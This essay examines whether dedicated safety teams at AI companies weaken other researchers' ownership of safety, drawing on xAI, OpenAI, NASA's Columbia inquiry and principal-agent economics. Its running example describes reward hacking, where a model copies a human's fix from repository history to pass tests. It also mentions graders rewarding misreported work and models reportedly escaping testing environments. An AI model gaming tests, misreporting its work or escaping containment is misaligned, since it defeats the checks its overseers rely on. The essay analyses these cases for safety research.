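# Does a dedicated safety team reduce safety ownership among other researchers?

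## What safety ownership means and how AI companies divide safety work

Companies that build the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, usually divide their research staff by purpose. Capability researchers try to improve what models can do. Some work on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Others work on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted to make high-scoring behavior more common. Safety teams try to make models safe or to judge whether they are. They test for dangerous abilities, build systems to monitor what models do, and work on alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking.

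The usual reason for having a dedicated safety team is that specialists learn things generalists don't have time to learn. But once a company employs people whose job is safety, everyone else may conclude that safety is not their responsibility. People in the field disagree about whether this happens and how much it would matter if it did.

### A task the model can cheat on

Suppose a capability researcher is designing a task for reinforcement learning. According to Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, a task has two parts: a prompt that gives the model an objective, and a grader, usually automatic, that scores the attempt. Here the objective is to fix a bug in a program, and the grader checks that the program passes some tests. The researcher reads a few attempts and sees that the model is looking up a human programmer's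 fix instead of repairing the bug itself. It can do this because its copy of the program still contains the later history, which includes the fixed version. (One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned this trick.) The tests pass, the model gets full marks, and training makes it more likely to look up the answer next time.

Researchers call this reward hacking. The US standards agency NIST advises AI developers to design training tasks carefully to prevent it. "Developer" here means a whole company, though, and someone inside it has to design the tasks.

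The researcher has three options. She can fix the task by stripping out the later history and running it again, which may take several rounds because models find new ways around a grader. She can report the flaw to the safety team or to whoever runs the training, so others can check whether the model has already learned to cheat this way and whether other tasks built from the same template have the same flaw. Or she can leave the flaw alone, since she has a deadline, this is one task among thousands, and the safety team has monitors that might catch the cheating later.

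Leaving reward hacking alone could do harm well beyond the task where it occurs. Rogero (2026) concluded in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that successful cheating during training reinforces a model's tendency to cheat, and that models also cheat outside tests.

The researcher in the example has a reason to fix the task that has nothing to do with safety, because a model learns little from a task it can cheat on. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a task at roughly $200 to $2,000, and the startup Mechanize estimates that training on each one uses about $2,400 of computing power, so a bad task wastes money. The interviewees named robustness to cheating as important more consistently than any other quality. Fixing the task may therefore show only good engineering, not ownership of safety. A more revealing test is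 whether the researcher fixes flaws that leave the model's abilities intact, such as a grader that gives full marks to a model that finishes the job but misreports how it did so.

Responsibility is also divided among several groups even without a safety team. Startups and data vendors build many of these tasks and sell them to the AI companies, whose own staff build others. A flaw can pass from a contractor to a vendor to a research group, and each can assume that someone further along will catch it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible and do less when others could also act. A safety team adds another group that the others can assume will catch the flaw, and that assumption is especially plausible.

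### Four parts of ownership

Safety ownership means treating safety as part of one's own job. It has four parts that can change independently: feeling responsible, putting in effort, speaking up, and being accountable for results.

Felt responsibility is whether the researcher thinks the flawed task is hers to deal with. The nearest direct evidence is about product managers. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers who used generative AI or built it into products, and surveyed 303 more people in product management. They found that uncertainty about what responsible AI required and a sense of diffused responsibility held people back from acting. Product managers decide what a product team works on next, and most have little to do with training frontier models, so the finding shows that some people in technology companies feel responsibility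 is diffused, but not how common that feeling is among capability researchers.

Effort is the time and care a researcher actually spends on safety. It can fall short of her sense of responsibility, because some safety work takes more than one person can give. Smith and colleagues found that product managers could review their own work or protect private data without special backing, but needed support from their superiors for audits and delayed launches. A researcher who feels fully responsible for a flawed task may still have no authority to delay the training run. Conversely, a mandatory checklist can make someone put in effort even if she doesn't think the problem is hers.

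Speaking up means telling someone who can act, but that person may not act. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped their testing environments and attacked other organizations. Executives told them that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. People may also speak up less while remaining just as concerned. After OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in October 2026, they wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. The three have an obvious interest in how people see their case, but the fear they describe could keep employees quiet without making them feel any less responsible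 for safety.

Accountability for results concerns whether the researcher or the person in charge of the training run must answer for a flaw if the model later cheats in earnest. It depends mostly on rules about who signs off, who has to explain an incident, and whose performance review it affects. A manager can change these rules in an afternoon, but a researcher's sense of responsibility probably takes longer to change.

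A new safety team could push these in opposite directions. The researcher might feel less responsible and spend fewer hours on her graders, yet report more flaws than before because someone now has the job of receiving reports. Ownership would then appear to rise if measured only by reports and to fall if measured only by hours. The number of reports is also an awkward measure because it rises when there are more flaws to find.

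### Ownership and total safety

Even a clear fall in ownership among capability researchers would not show that the company had become less safe. In a hypothetical company, 100 capability researchers each spend two hours a week on safety, 200 hours in all. The company then hires ten safety researchers who each work 40 hours a week, and the capability researchers respond by cutting their own safety work to one hour each. Economists would call this crowding out. Ownership among capability researchers, measured by effort, halves, but the company's total safety work rises from 200 hours a week to 500.

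That sum counts every hour equally, but the flawed task suggests that some hours are worth more than others. The person who built the task can spot the leaked answer in minutes, while a specialist in another department may never open the file. If an hour from the task's designer is worth five hours from a specialist, the company starts with the equivalent of 1,000 specialist hours and ends with 900, so total safety falls. The ratio surely varies by problem. It may be high for catching a broken grader, but the specialist's hour may well be more valuable for working out whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

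An experiment on teams of AI agents shows how easy it is to confuse the two quantities. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a language model build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coder agents running on the same model. The agents had to balance catching more sepsis cases against the cost of treatment. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the lone agent's. Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team across the five models. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible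 for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap between the team and the lone agent.

This is a rare comparison of the same team with and without a designated safety role, and total safety went up with the role. On a second task, a news recommender, adding the lead alone helped only inconsistently. The comparison doesn't settle what happened to ownership among the other seven coders, because Srinivasan and colleagues reported whether *any* agent tested the finished system or tried to fix a problem. A lead who did all the testing while the others stopped caring would produce the same figure as a lead who prompted everyone to test. The coders were also AI agents following written instructions, without careers or colleagues to consider.

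### How companies arrange the work

"Having a safety team" covers several arrangements, and the researcher with the flawed task would face a different situation under each.

In the simplest arrangement, safety specialists form a separate department with its own managers. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page lists teams for technical safety, ethics, governance and security. The researcher who wants to report the flaw she found has to take it to another department, possibly to someone she has never met.

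A company can instead embed specialists in the research teams, where they attend the same meetings and see tasks while colleagues are still building them. It can be hard to tell from outside whether safety staff are embedded or separate. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had handed areas such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff within existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders in these areas all reported to the head of safety.

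The idea of champions comes from software companies, where a security champion is a developer who takes on security duties within her team without joining the security department. The equivalent at an AI company would be a reinforcement learning researcher who checks her colleagues' graders alongside her ordinary work and knows whom to call when something looks wrong.

Review before release comes at the end of the process, when a committee examines a model and can delay it or demand changes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies on severe risks, nine of which set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The reviewers may work outside the research organization. At OpenAI, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the nonprofit parent oversees safety decisions through a Safety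 and Security Committee that can require measures to reduce risk. However, the flawed task may be months old by the time a release committee meets, and the reviewers will notice it only if the behavior it taught the model appears in their tests.

The last arrangement makes the research lead accountable for the model that a training run produces. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that frontier reinforcement learning runs should continue only if they have structured safety documentation. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the activity is safe enough to go ahead. Under these guidelines, the senior leader of a training run is directly responsible for the safety case, and that responsibility counts in performance reviews, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reported for the Chinese financial site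 Wallstreetcn. Giving one person both the research and safety jobs is a weaker arrangement, because that person may be accountable to superiors for only one of them. Cofounder Jimmy Ba held both jobs at Elon Musk's company xAI until February 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company*.

Companies combine these arrangements freely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes different safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Companies with a dedicated safety team almost always use other arrangements too, which makes the team's own effect hard to isolate.

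### The comparison a fair test needs

The ideal test of how a safety team affects other researchers' ownership would compare the same company with and without the team, at the same time and working on the same models. The closest practical version would be a trial in which a company with twenty research groups randomly assigned safety specialists to ten of them. The company could then track felt responsibility, effort, reports, accountability and the number of flawed tasks that got through in all twenty groups. Even this trial would not fully isolate the team's effect, because researchers in the other ten groups would know that the company employed safety specialists elsewhere.

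Companies have little reason to run such a trial, and their past reorganizations are weak evidence in its place. They create safety teams when they are growing quickly or when their models start to worry them, and they dissolve them during other upheavals. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported that Musk reorganized xAI in February 2026 into four areas, none of them safety. Two cofounders, including Ba, had just announced their departures, and at least six other researchers had left in the preceding weeks. If the remaining staff later took more or less care, it would be impossible to tell which of these changes was the cause. Comparing companies is also unreliable, because a firm that pays for a large safety team has probably also hired researchers who already cared about safety. And if a company did not ask its researchers how responsible they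 felt before a change, it cannot find out afterwards.

Three positions remain open because the decisive comparison is missing. The first is that a safety team weakens everyone else's responsibility, so safety has to belong to all researchers. After former employees said Musk had dismantled xAI's safety department, MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) relayed his version of this position, that "everyone's job is safety." The second is that without a safety team nobody does the work, because capability researchers have other goals and deadlines, and much of the work takes expertise they lack. The third is that a safety team does little damage to ownership, and may strengthen it, as long as the people who train the model remain accountable for how it behaves.

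## The case that a safety team weakens everyone else's responsibility

Musk has publicly defended a version of this position. In February 2026, as staff were leaving xAI, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz shared remarks that former employees had made to The Verge. One had said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." Another said that engineers put their work straight into the live product, for a long time without any human review. Musk replied that everyone's job at xAI was safety, and that it was "not some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders." He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no safety teams and made the safest car and the safest rocket. Mowshowitz reprinted the exchange in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*.

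*Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quoted Musk in September 2026 calling the danger of AI "very significant." His disagreement is about who should deal with it. He made two independent claims, implying that a safety department takes the job away from everyone else and saying outright that such a department has no power and exists to reassure outsiders.

### Tesla and SpaceX

Tesla and SpaceX probably both have safety staff, which weakens Musk's use of them as examples of companies with excellent safety records and no such staff. According to Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Tesla has an Environmental, Health & Safety team, and SpaceX has a flight safety team and a mission assurance team, though he cites no company documents. A team with Tesla's title would normally handle factory workers' safety and pollution, so Musk could still say that the engineers who design the cars are responsible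 for how they perform in a crash. The SpaceX teams are stronger evidence against him, because flight safety is what he was praising.

Tesla's safety record is good, though Musk overstated it. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, gave the Model 3 five stars, its top rating. It also sent Tesla a cease-and-desist letter for claiming that the car had the lowest probability of injury of any vehicle ever tested (Fox Business, *Cease-and-desist*). NHTSA warns companies in its guidelines that such comparisons mislead buyers.

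SpaceX has a good record in flight but a poor one on the ground. In 2022 its site near Brownsville, Texas, had 4.8 injuries or illnesses per 100 workers, six times the space-industry average of 0.8, according to figures from a Reuters investigation quoted in jatan.space's *A worrisome report on safety issues at SpaceX*. In January of that year, a part flew off a rocket engine during a pressure test and fractured someone's skull. Eight former employees familiar with the accident blamed a series of safety failures, according to Reuters' *At SpaceX, worker injuries soar in Elon Musk's rush to Mars*.

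The workers in these accounts often did treat safety as their job. A former welder told Reuters that he had asked managers for respirators because dust filled the tent where he worked, but that they never provided any. Robert Markert, a longtime supervisor, says he warned SpaceX's leaders that part of the process for recovering rocket fairings could easily kill someone. He alleges that they ignored him because the existing method was cheaper, and he was out of the job a few months later, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *SpaceX faces lawsuits over alleged retaliation for safety concerns* (2025). If these accounts are right, both men felt responsible and spoke up but could not change anything.

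Researchers have less incentive to prevent a flawed training task than engineers have to prevent a rocket explosion, which is public and may destroy a customer's satellite. A flawed task is more like bad air in a tent, which harms people slowly and costs the company much less. The model's scores go up, nobody outside the company sees the task, and if the model cheats a year later, it will be hard to tell which task caused it.

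Outside specialists also check cars and rockets. NHTSA crash-tests cars, and Musk's own evidence for SpaceX was that NASA, which has many safety engineers, trusts its Dragon capsule to carry astronauts. Outside testers of AI models, however, usually see a finished model, long after its training tasks have shaped it.

### A safety team at xAI after all

At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, Speaker Julie Menin said she had used Grok, the chatbot made by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), to make a sexualized image of herself within seconds. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who manages government affairs for the company, answered that her safety team "could look into that specific instance," according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026). She may have meant people who handle complaints about images, not alignment researchers. Still, she was offering to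 send the problem to a specialist team, which Musk had said his companies did without.

Devin Kim, a former engineer, told the same hearing that only three of the company's 200 technical employees worked on AI safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Kim is suing the company, alleging that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety problems to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). His account is one side of a lawsuit. It partly supports Musk, because three people out of 200 might well be a department with no power, but Musk ran the company and could have given them more power.

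New Mexico has since tried to hold Musk personally responsible. In a lawsuit filed on December 1, 2026, the state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children and that the companies behind it ignored years of warnings, including some from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, some employees were already doing what Musk says everyone should do, and the people above them did not act on their warnings.

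### Buffett on risk control

Warren Buffett made a more careful version of the argument after the 2008 financial crisis. In a letter to shareholders of Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate he ran, he wrote that "a CEO must not delegate risk control." He said he personally started and monitored every derivatives contract on Berkshire's books, except some minor ones and some at subsidiaries. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price, and they had helped cause several banks to fail. "If Berkshire ever gets in trouble, it will be my fault," he wrote, adding that no risk committee or chief risk officer would be to blame (reprinted in Value Investing World, 2010). He also said that the board of a huge financial institution neglects its duty if it doesn't hold the chief executive fully responsible for risk, and that a chief executive who can't handle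 this should find another job. Salon (2010) took this as a barely disguised criticism of the average bank boss.

Musk and Buffett both distrust handing safety to specialists, but Buffett would take responsibility for it himself, while Musk would give it to everyone. At a company with 200 engineers, Musk's approach leaves each of them with 199 colleagues who might deal with a problem instead, so responsibility can diffuse even without a safety team. Buffett's version is stronger because it avoids this difficulty.

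Buffett's example does not carry over easily to AI companies, because the head of a training run cannot read every attempt at thousands of tasks the way a chief executive can look at every large derivatives contract. Governance Intelligence's *Missing the target* (2010), a commentary that builds on the letter, suggests that even Buffett most likely had help with the mathematics. He kept for himself the decision about which risks to take. The head of a training run could likewise decide whether to train on a set of tasks with known flaws, while relying on others to find the flaws.

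### How a team could weaken ownership

The argument has three steps, and the researcher with the flawed task can go through all of them.

First, she assumes that the safety team has the matter covered. This need not be lazy. Suppose the fix would take $500 worth of her time, and a flaw that survives would cost the company $5,000. If nobody else is looking, she should obviously fix it. If she thinks the safety team has a 95% chance of catching the problem before it does any damage, the expected cost of leaving it is only $250, and she would do better to get on with something else. In general it is worth fixing the flaw when

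(1 − q) × H > C,

where C is the cost of the fix, H is the harm if nobody catches the flaw, and q is the chance that someone else does. The trouble is that she has to guess q. If the team's real chance is 50%, leaving the flaw costs $2,500 on average, five times what the fix would have cost. She is unlikely to find this out, because a flaw that nobody catches produces no report. (Whether people actually cut back like this is a question for the experiments on shared responsibility.)

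When a safety team does the checking, other researchers get worse at seeing problems. A researcher learns what cheating looks like by reading many of a model's attempts at a task and being suspicious of the good ones. If another department does the reading, new researchers never get this practice, and experienced ones fall out of it. A safety team could also have the opposite effect. A capability researcher who eats lunch every day with someone who worries about reward hacking may start to notice it herself. This seems much more likely when the safety specialists sit with the research team than when they work in another building.

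Finally, decisions pass to people who know the system less well. The researcher built the task, while a safety specialist may see only a success rate that looks a little high. A Governance Intelligence commentary makes a similar point about companies in general. New threats may not show up in backward-looking statistics, and regulators may miss them because they work from rulebooks written after earlier disasters. The commentary therefore treats risk departments as backstops and the people running the business as the first line of defense.

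Each step makes the others worse. Specialists who know less about the tasks depend on researchers to report anything odd, but researchers who have lost the habit of looking have less to report.

### When a second check makes things worse

Adding a second check can let more flaws through if it makes the first check weaker. In an invented example, a company's researchers build 100 flawed tasks and catch 90 of them, so 10 get through. The company then sets up a safety team that catches 60% of the flawed tasks that reach it. If the researchers stay as careful as before, the team catches 6 of the remaining 10 and only 4 get through. But if the researchers relax and catch only 70, then 30 reach the team, which misses 12, two more than got through before the team existed.

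With a team this good, the company is worse off only if the researchers' own catch rate falls below 75%. So the argument holds only if researchers become much less careful, the safety team is weak, or there is some of both. The argument is stronger if the researchers and the safety team tend to miss the same problems. If both rely on the same automated test for cheating, a trick that fools the test gets past both of them, and the team's real catch rate for that trick is close to zero.

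Even if a safety team does weaken other researchers' ownership of safety, that gives little reason to think that removing the team would restore it. Suppose the company with 12 flaws getting through dissolves its safety team. If the researchers immediately went back to catching 90, 10 would get through, 2 fewer than with the team. If they kept catching 70, 30 would get through. They would have to catch at least 88 to match the result with the team in place.

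Other researchers may not regain ownership of safety quickly after the safety team leaves. They have the same deadlines as before, and bonuses and promotions still reward a more capable model. Nobody has given them the authority to hold up a training run. They will need time to relearn the skill they lost, and the people who could have taught them may have left with the safety team. They might feel more responsible immediately, but that is only one part of ownership, and they may not put more effort into safety.

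In his reply to Musk, Mowshowitz agreed that safety should be everyone's job but denied that this "get[s] you out of having a dedicated team." He argued that security, recruiting and testing are everyone's job too, yet companies still employ specialists for them. This is a fair answer to Musk's slogan but a weaker answer to the arithmetic above, because a company may need both shared responsibility and a dedicated team and still find that the team reduces other researchers' sense of responsibility.

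### Safety staff as cover

Musk's complaint about a "fake department" gives his side a better reason for removing the team, because if the team has no power, removing it loses nothing.

Governance Intelligence suggested in 2010 that a company might appoint a chief risk officer to have somebody to blame, or to run a compliance office that nobody values. The worst motive, according to the commentary, is to present a facade of risk management, so that when anyone asks whether risks are under control, the company can answer that it has a chief risk officer. Some critics of AI companies similarly argue that employing safety researchers helps a company look careful, put off stricter rules and recruit idealistic engineers who might otherwise stay away.

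A safety team that serves as cover can mislead people inside the company as well as outside it, which can weaken researchers' sense of ownership. In the example of the 100 flawed tasks, suppose that the safety team finds plenty of problems but managers ignore all of them. The researchers don't know this, so they still relax and catch only 70 flaws, and 30 get through instead of the original 10. Musk's remedy of dissolving the team makes sense in this case, because no more flaws would get through even if the researchers never recovered their earlier care, and fewer would if they recovered any of it.

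But the company could also start acting on what the team finds. If the team then caught 60% of the flaws that reached it, the number getting through would fall from 30 to 12, even if the researchers stayed as careless as before. Musk had the power to do this at xAI. A team lacks power because the company's leaders choose not to give it more, and the same leaders will still be in charge after the team is gone.

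A company can appear to take safety seriously without a safety team, because its executives can reassure the public by talking, which is cheaper than paying researchers. Legum raised this suspicion about the AI executives who called for more attention to safety in September 2026, and described the proposals of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as relatively toothless. A statement that safety is everyone's job can also reassure outsiders, and it is harder to check than a department, because outsiders can ask how many people work in a department and whether they have ever stopped a release.

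Even Governance Intelligence, which scorns the facade, would keep the chief risk officer, provided that the chief executive takes the lead on risk. It argues that the people running a business tend to be cheerleaders for their own plans, so the board needs expert advice from someone who isn't.

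## The case that without a safety team nobody does the work

A dedicated safety team can give a company independent advice. Its members also have time set aside for safety, and they know things that other researchers don't. Defenders can admit that the team may make other researchers relax about safety, but they claim those researchers were doing so little safety work that the company has little to lose.

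### Time that deadlines can't take

A researcher has built a grader that gives a model full marks for misreporting its work. She could fix it in an afternoon, but the fix won't raise the model's scores. Her manager can see by the end of the week whether her new tasks made the model better at programming, but may never see that it misreports its work less often. So she puts the fix off, and next week she has another deadline. A safety researcher has time to make the fix because the company pays him to do this kind of work.

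Economists have a model of this problem in which nobody is lazy or careless. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay a worker with several duties when it can measure only some of them. One of their examples was paying teachers by test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher gave her geography students answers to the state test, which is similar to reward hacking by an AI model.

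In symbols, let t₁ be the hours a researcher spends on capability work and t₂ the hours she spends on safety. The company sees only a noisy measure of her capability work, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is luck. It pays her a salary β and a bonus of α for each unit of x:

w = αx + β.

Work also has a personal cost to her, c(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on her total hours. Leaving aside a deduction for risk, which doesn't change how she splits her time, she ends up on average with

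αt₁ + β − c(t₁ + t₂).

If a researcher moves an hour from safety to capability work, her total hours stay the same but her pay rises by α. She gains from every such move as long as α is above zero, however small, so she keeps moving hours until she spends none on safety (t₂ = 0).

Real jobs are less extreme, because an hour of one kind of work doesn't always displace a full hour of the other. Suppose each extra hour of capability work displaces k hours of safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus then comes to

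α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + N).

Here B₁ is the value to the company of one more hour of capability work, B₂ is the value of one more hour of safety work, and N is larger when the measure is noisier or the employee is more risk-averse. If both kinds of hour are worth 1 and k is 0.5, the numerator is 0.5, so the bonus should be half what it would be if safety work were worthless. If a safety hour is worth 3 instead, the numerator is −0.5, and the company should pay no bonus for capability work.

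### An illustrative example

Suppose a researcher can divide 10 hours a week between capability work and safety work. Each hour of capability work earns her 1 point towards her performance review, but an hour of safety work earns only 0.3 because her manager notices little of it. Every hour she moves to safety lowers her score by 0.7 points, so she does no safety work. A company that wants to keep its bonuses can hire a second person to do it.

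The company then hires a second employee and judges him only on safety. He does 10 hours of safety work a week, raising the total from 0 to 10. The first researcher was doing no safety work, so he crowds out none, and her ownership, measured by effort, stays at zero.

This result depends on the second employee being assigned to safety. If the company had hired a second capability researcher on the same terms, it would have 20 hours of capability work and still none on safety. The safety employee doesn't need a large reward, because nothing else he could do with his time would pay more.

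The example starts from the assumption most favorable to a safety team. If the first researcher had done 3 hours anyway out of conscience, and stopped when the new man arrived, the total would have risen only from 3 hours to 10, and her 3 hours might have been worth more than 3 of his.

### Flat pay or separate jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis also supports a remedy that needs no safety team, which is to stop paying bonuses. They assume people enjoy working up to a certain number of hours. On a flat salary, the researcher will willingly work those hours and won't mind how she splits them, so the company can ask for seven hours of capability work and three of safety. That would keep safety work with the people who train the model.

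But an AI company controls only some of its researchers' rewards. Even on flat pay, a researcher whose model beats a record may also gain a reputation, job offers from rival companies and the pleasure of seeing the model work.

The alternative is to split the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled an employer who can divide many small tasks between two employees. They found that the employer does best by making only one employee responsible for each task, with one getting the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other getting those that are hardest to measure. The employees are identical at the start, so the case for specialists holds even if safety work takes no special talent or training.

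This is nearly the opposite of Musk's rule that safety is everyone's job. In the model, the employer can now give a strong bonus to the employee with the measurable tasks, because she has no other duties to neglect. A capability researcher then has no ownership of safety by design, and the company will probably reward her for capability even more than before.

The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite for their theory comes from sales and fast food. Electronic component makers tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents when it was hard to measure what each person sold. Managers of company-owned burger restaurants typically got no bonus on sales or profit, while franchisees running near-identical restaurants kept at least 90% of sales before their costs. Both patterns fit the theory, but neither is much evidence of how researchers would treat safety.

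Holmstrom and Milgrom also warn that an employer can't always separate quality from output, because a worker may always be able to trade attention to detail for speed. The flawed grader is an example, since whoever writes it decides how careful to be while writing. Testing whether a finished model helps with biological weapons is much easier to hand to someone else.

Their model of job design also leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, such as fixing a task that an AI model can cheat on. Capability researchers already have reason to do that work, so it is too strong to say that nobody does safety work without a safety team. The claim is convincing for safety work that doesn't raise scores, and a separate team is a good solution when that work can be done apart from training.

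### Expertise

A specialist also sees more cases. Suppose one training task in 200 contains a particular trick for fooling the grader. A researcher who builds 20 tasks a year will see it about once a decade. A safety researcher who reviews 1,000 tasks a year will see it about five times a year, and should soon know what to look for.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows what can happen when this kind of experience is missing. A piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's wing during its launch in January 2003. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers at the contractor Boeing estimated the damage with a computer model named Crater. The foam was 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

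An experienced team in California had handled this analysis, but Boeing had recently moved the work to Houston. On Columbia's last flight, the Houston engineers worked without guidance from California for the first time, and neither they nor NASA's managers asked for help. A few months earlier, the shuttle program had predicted that the move would increase the risk to its missions.

These were ordinary engineers, so the episode supports expertise in general more than a safety department. A closer parallel is Naval Reactors, which runs nuclear propulsion for the US Navy and which the board compared with NASA. Its director serves for at least eight years, and its staff record the reasons for every technical requirement. Since 1996 it had taught more than 5,000 people the lessons of NASA's loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The board observed that NASA had not used its past accidents to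 train new engineers. Specialists who teach this way can make other people better at safety, which is the opposite of what Musk fears.

### A safety organization that kept quiet

NASA had safety staff in the groups that assessed the foam strike on the shuttle Columbia and managed its flight, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that these staff were "largely silent." Engineers who wanted pictures of the damaged shuttle in orbit had to make the case themselves, and managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have shown the damage.

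The board blamed the silence largely on how NASA had organized and funded safety. The safety offices at its space centers got most of their funding from the shuttle program, so the people checking the program depended on it for their jobs, and its budget affected how much safety work it could buy. The shuttle program manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had a safety staff of one. At the Johnson Space Center, a single official advised the program on safety and also ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he had to give an independent opinion of his own work.

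NASA listed 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, about three-quarters. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress ordered NASA to set up separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programs they oversaw. After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority. In 1990 congressional auditors pointed out that safety offices at the space centers still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw, and this hadn't changed by 2003. NASA had had dedicated safety offices for more than three decades when it lost Columbia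 that year, so setting them up was not enough to prevent the accident.

### Why the board wanted separate funding

The board asked for an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board separately recommended that headquarters take direct control of the shuttle program's safety organization and give it its own resources.

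The reasoning applies to honest and careful managers as much as to reckless ones. Someone who runs a program has to worry about money and deadlines, which can shift their judgment of acceptable risk without anyone noticing. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The head of an AI training run has the same conflict when deciding whether a set of graders is good enough to use.

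The board drew on organizations that kept technical authority away from program managers. Naval Reactors had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation checks US Air Force launches and faces no cost or schedule pressure. Those rockets had a failure rate of 2.9%, against 14.6% in the commercial sector. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the board picked these organizations for their good records and did not look for independent safety bodies that had failed. Air Force and commercial rockets may also have differed in many ways besides who checked them.

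A safety team at an AI company would be less independent than this in one respect. Its members often own shares in the company, so they too may gain when it releases a model. Separate funding would protect them from the head of research but not from the interests of the company as a whole. (NASA headquarters wanted the shuttle to fly too.)

### When a separate team lacks power or knowledge

A separate team may be unable to change anything, and some of the board's own findings support this objection. NASA had cut system safety engineering off from mainstream engineering, which was part of the reason it was too weak to affect the shuttle's design. In meetings, safety staff could either approve what the engineers had done or argue with people who almost always had more information and better means of analysis.

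Moving safety staff closer to the work can make them less independent. At the Kennedy Space Center, NASA had put quality inspectors inside the department that prepared shuttles for flight, and the board worried that they would become too familiar with the work to judge it. In Naval Reactors, the independent staff were the engineers who set the technical requirements, so they knew the machinery as well as anyone. A comparable AI safety team would write the standards for graders and know how to run the training code.

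The case for a dedicated team therefore depends on three conditions. The first is a budget that the head of research cannot cut. At an AI company, that budget must include computing power, because the team can't test a large model without it. This is why pledges like OpenAI's promise of computing power to its Superalignment team matter. Money remains a worry at NASA too. According to NASA, the 2025 annual report of its safety advisory panel named technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges. The panel's principles for that authority include adequate resources and assured independence from cost and schedule pressure, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*.

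The team also needs access to the training tasks, the model's attempts at them and unreleased versions of the model, early enough to act on what it finds. It must also have people who can understand this material, because otherwise nobody will read it.

Its last requirement is the right to stop work. In 2002 a task force advising NASA proposed that launches should need three keys, one of them held by an independent safety group. The board thought this arrangement imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt launch preparations or step in during a flight. A veto over an AI training run would work similarly.

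A right to stop work can exist on paper but have no effect. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the board found that this was not true in practice. The effect of such a right depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If the safety team can delay a training run only by showing that the model is dangerous, it will usually fail, because it has less time with the model than the people training it. Requiring the head of the run to show that the model is safe enough makes missing evidence a reason to wait.

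NASA adopted a version of the board's main recommendation, according to its *Technical Authority FAQs*. Under its later rules, a safety lead paid by a project can support the process but cannot hold technical authority over that project, according to a presentation hosted by the National Academies. The pressure to go ahead continued after these changes. In 2024 NASA sent two astronauts to the International Space Station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, and five thrusters failed as it approached. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, technical teams told investigators that they had too little time to evaluate the data, and some people felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe.

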